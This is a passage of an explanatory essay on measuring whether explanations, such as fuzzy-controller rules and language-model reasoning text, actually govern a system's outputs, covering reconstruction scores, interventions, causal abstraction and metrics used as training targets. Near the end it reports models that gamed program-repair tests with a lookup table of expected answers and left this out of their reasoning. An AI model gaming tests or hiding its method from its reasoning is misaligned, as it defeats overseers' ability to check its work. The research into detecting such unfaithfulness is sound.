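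None of the six indices detects the bypass in the fan. Leakage scores also failed to detect one among the robot classifiers, where the energy-based model had the lowest scores even though it predicted its labels from the image and not from its concepts.

### What the description reproduces by itself

The most direct measure is to work out the output from the description alone and compare it with what the system does. If y is the system's output and d is the output that the description gives, the score is

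1 − (average of (y − d)²) / (variance of y)

The index is 1 if the description reproduces every output, 0 if the description does only as well as always giving the average, and negative if it does worse.

With the correction, the rules give 65 at 30 degrees, but the fan runs at 35. Over the whole range the score falls from 1 to −3, so this measure detects the correction. The score also depends on the correction's size, and a constant correction of 5 would lower it only to 0.92.

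The score depends on which curves are used to turn the rules into numbers. With the curves stored in the controller, it stays at 1 after the swap, because the rules and the fan share the same exchanged curves. With the curves a reader would assume, it is −3. For the overlap, the score is 1 with the stored curves and −80 with the reader's. The reader's curves are the right choice for finding out what people can learn from the rules. The stored curves help to find the cause, since a high score with them and a low score with the reader's curves means that the labels have lost their ordinary meaning.

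For reasoning text, Jia and colleagues use a separate language model as the reader. They give it only the text and measure how uncertain it remains about the answer. Using the model that wrote the text would be circular. Of the two models they compared, the one that acknowledged hints more often scored better on this measure.

A description can match all of a model's outputs even if the model doesn't use it to compute them. The bypassed fan scores 1 with either set of curves. In Quine's terms, the rules fit its behaviour, but the stored table guides it. Reasoning text can score well just by stating the final answer. Overlap between activations is no better at identifying causes, as Wang and colleagues found when they removed the shared features.

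### Editing the rules and holding them still

Two interventions come closer to the definition of binding. In the editing test, an engineer lowers the speed in the "high" rule by 20 and checks whether the fan slows by 15 at 30 degrees, as a reader would expect. In the holding test, the engineer fixes the membership degrees of "low" and "high" at their values for 30 degrees, then changes the thermometer reading from 30 to 10. If only the rules determine the fan's speed, it shouldn't change.

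| Test | Correction | Swap | Overlap | Humidity | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone, stored curves (1) | Yes: −3 | No: 1 | No: 1 | No: 1, because the stored curves include the squaring | No: 1 |
| Rules alone, reader's curves (1) | Yes: −3 | Yes: −3 | Yes: −80 | Yes: 0.82 | No: 1 |
| Editing (slows by 15) | No: slows by 15 | Yes: slows by 5 | Yes: slows by 10.5 | Yes, in damp air: slows by 11.25 | Yes: no change |
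| Holding (no change) | Yes: speeds up by 60 | No: the speed depends only on the degrees | No: same reason | No: humidity acts through the degrees | Yes: slows by 30 |

Neither intervention is enough by itself. The editing test misses the correction because the network adds the same amount before and after the edit. The holding test misses every change that acts through the degrees. Together they detect all five if someone runs the editing test on a damp day.

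For a language model, the equivalent tests replace the reasoning text or the question. A separate model is a poor substitute for the original in these tests. Jia and colleagues point out that removing the text and checking another model's answer shows whether that other model's answer depends on the text. If the other model can solve the problem from the prompt alone, the text will look unnecessary even if the original model depended on it.

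### Unusual states and spare routes

Interventions can mislead too. The holding test keeps the degrees at their values for 30° while the thermometer reads 10°, a state the fan never enters by itself. Suppose the controller has a safety check that stops the fan whenever the two disagree. The speed would drop from 65 to 0, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that something other than the rules sets the speed in normal use.

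Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often push a network's activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. In cases they call pernicious, the shift activates pathways that are dormant in normal use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

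Experimenters can reduce the risk. Grant and colleagues adapted a training loss that keeps the edited activations closer to natural ones. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which studies why merged models fail, describes a more practical approach. Its edit changes the activations only as much as the causal question requires and stays within the variation the model already shows across prompts. The paper repeats the same edit at five depths and on three sets of prompts to test whether the result depends on the context.

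Editing a description often avoids the problem. For example, changing 80 to 60 produces a controller that an engineer could have built. If people will correct the description, the edited states are also part of normal use. When a doctor overwrites a concept and the diagnosis changes strangely, the doctor has found a real fault, even if the edited state is unnatural.

A backup route causes the opposite mistake, as in the fan that uses a stored table when its rules are missing. Earlier research suggests that language models can also compensate when an experimenter removes a component. If an experimenter can only delete the description, not alter it, finding no change afterward is weak evidence that the deleted part did nothing.

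### Matching any network to any algorithm

Anyone can find the 80 in the fan's rules. In a neural network, researchers have to search for the part that corresponds to a step in their explanation, and if their search method is too flexible, they will always find one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, demonstrate this for causal abstraction, a method of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In one of their tasks, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and a language model has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores a single value, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person named, and then answers with the other person. The test has four steps:

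1. Run the algorithm on this sentence, but replace the stored value with the one from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver. The algorithm now answers "Kristi".
2. Choose an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activations in a layer so that the stored value is supposed to sit in one place.
3. Replace what is in that place with what the network has there for the other sentence, and let the network finish.
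4. Count how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Researchers train the alignment map to make the answers match. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists for any algorithm and network that together meet five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite texts are. Every layer must preserve the information about the input, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The algorithm's steps must fit the order in which the network computes, and the network must solve the task.

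In practice, the last condition was unnecessary. With a sufficiently complex map, language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although such models can't do the task. Small models that had finished training without learning the task also matched the algorithm, though less closely. In these cases the match must come from the map, so a high score is not evidence about the network.

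One reply is to allow only simple maps. With linear maps, the match improved roughly as the largest model learned the task, and became nearly perfect only once training had finished. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the restriction formally. A linear map would also miss information stored in non-linear ways, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information like this.

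Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained one that made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. The model's activations happened to contain one direction that separated "man" from "woman" and another that changed the verb, and the map linked them. An engineer could similarly make light appear to control the fan by reading a light sensor that the controller ignores and turning the speed dial to match.

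A more plausible case involved addition. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might store the 1 carried from 7 + 4. *Parasite Features* reports a linear map that seemed to find this value, since replacing it with the value from a sum without a carry tended to lower the answer by 10, from 91 to 81. But removing the map's two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently didn't need them to add, even though they could control the answer. The paper calls this strong evidence rather than proof, because the model may have compensated for the loss.

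Another reply is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex map failed. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works beyond the training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this kind of generalization their main point in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map exists, because the map does give control over the output, but they argue that a match is a poor explanation if it doesn't help to predict new cases. For example, if a child really solves a task by comparing two shapes, comparing two faces and then checking whether the results agree, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces.

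That seems the right standard for claims about activations. The theorem is a much weaker objection to tests that edit a visible description, because the ordinary meaning of the words fixes the map before the experiment begins. "High" means a high temperature, and "13 cm" means the length of the third side, so nobody can search for a reading that makes the test succeed. The problem returns only if someone reinterprets the words afterwards. The swapped fan's rules are perfectly accurate if "high" is read as cold, which is why the score with the stored curves was 1.

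### When an index becomes a training target

An index that works as a test may stop working once an algorithm tries to maximise it. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* describes X-ANFIS, a system that alternates between two training steps. One reduces the prediction error. The other moves the centres of neighbouring curves until the distance D between the curves is 0.5, on inputs rescaled to 0–1. D combines the gap between the centres with the difference between the widths, as in the distinguishability measure for bell-shaped curves.

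X-ANFIS reached 0.50 on all nine datasets, compared with 0.08 to 0.16 for ordinary ANFIS. The loss in accuracy was usually small. The share of variance explained fell from 0.94 to 0.92 on power-plant data, but from 0.56 to 0.43 on aerofoil-noise data.

Because D counts differences in width, two curves with the same centre and widths of 0.1 and 0.6 are 0.5 apart, even though the narrow one lies entirely inside the wide one. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* freezes the widths during the step that adjusts D, because shrinking the curves could leave gaps between them, but the other step still changes the widths. The main experiments used five rules, and five centres between 0 and 1 can be at most 0.25 apart on average. If the centres stayed in that range, as the design intends, much of the distance of 0.5 must have come from differences in width.

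The same paper shows that systems with equal scores can space their curves differently. A rival system that combined both goals in a single loss also scored about 0.50 in a test with ten rules, but some of its curves bunched together and others left large gaps, while X-ANFIS spaced its curves almost evenly. Neither system's target covers the rules' conclusions, which least squares fits to the overall output, so conclusions like −250 and 350 can occur even with a perfect D.

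Training for faithfulness has given more encouraging results, perhaps because the researchers didn't reward the score itself. Jia and colleagues trained models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing tests the models could see. The models learned to cheat by storing the expected answers in a lookup table. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary reinforcement learning, their reasoning text described routine debugging and almost never mentioned the table.

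One alternative method left the reward unchanged but let only the positions in the reasoning text contribute directly to the model's weight updates. The models still cheated, but the lookup table now usually appeared in their reasoning. The method also worked when the model was trained on mathematics problems without hints. When the researchers later added wrong hints, this model followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained one, but when it followed a hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time.

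This is better evidence than the rise in the reasoning text's gradient share, because a method that controls gradients might well improve a gradient-based measure, whereas nobody had rewarded the models for mentioning the table. Success on one task did not guarantee success on another. Another method, which blocked the training signal from the answer directly to the prompt, made hints more visible in arithmetic but did not make cheating any more visible in program repair.

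Any of the tests on the fan could become unreliable in the same way if the controller were trained on it. Suppose training repeatedly changes the 80 in the "high" rule to 60 and rewards the right response. The controller could keep using its stored table and switch to a second one whenever it finds a 60 in the rule. It would then pass that test at every temperature but still ignore a change to 70. An engineer who wants to know whether the rules control the fan should test it with edits that were not used in training.
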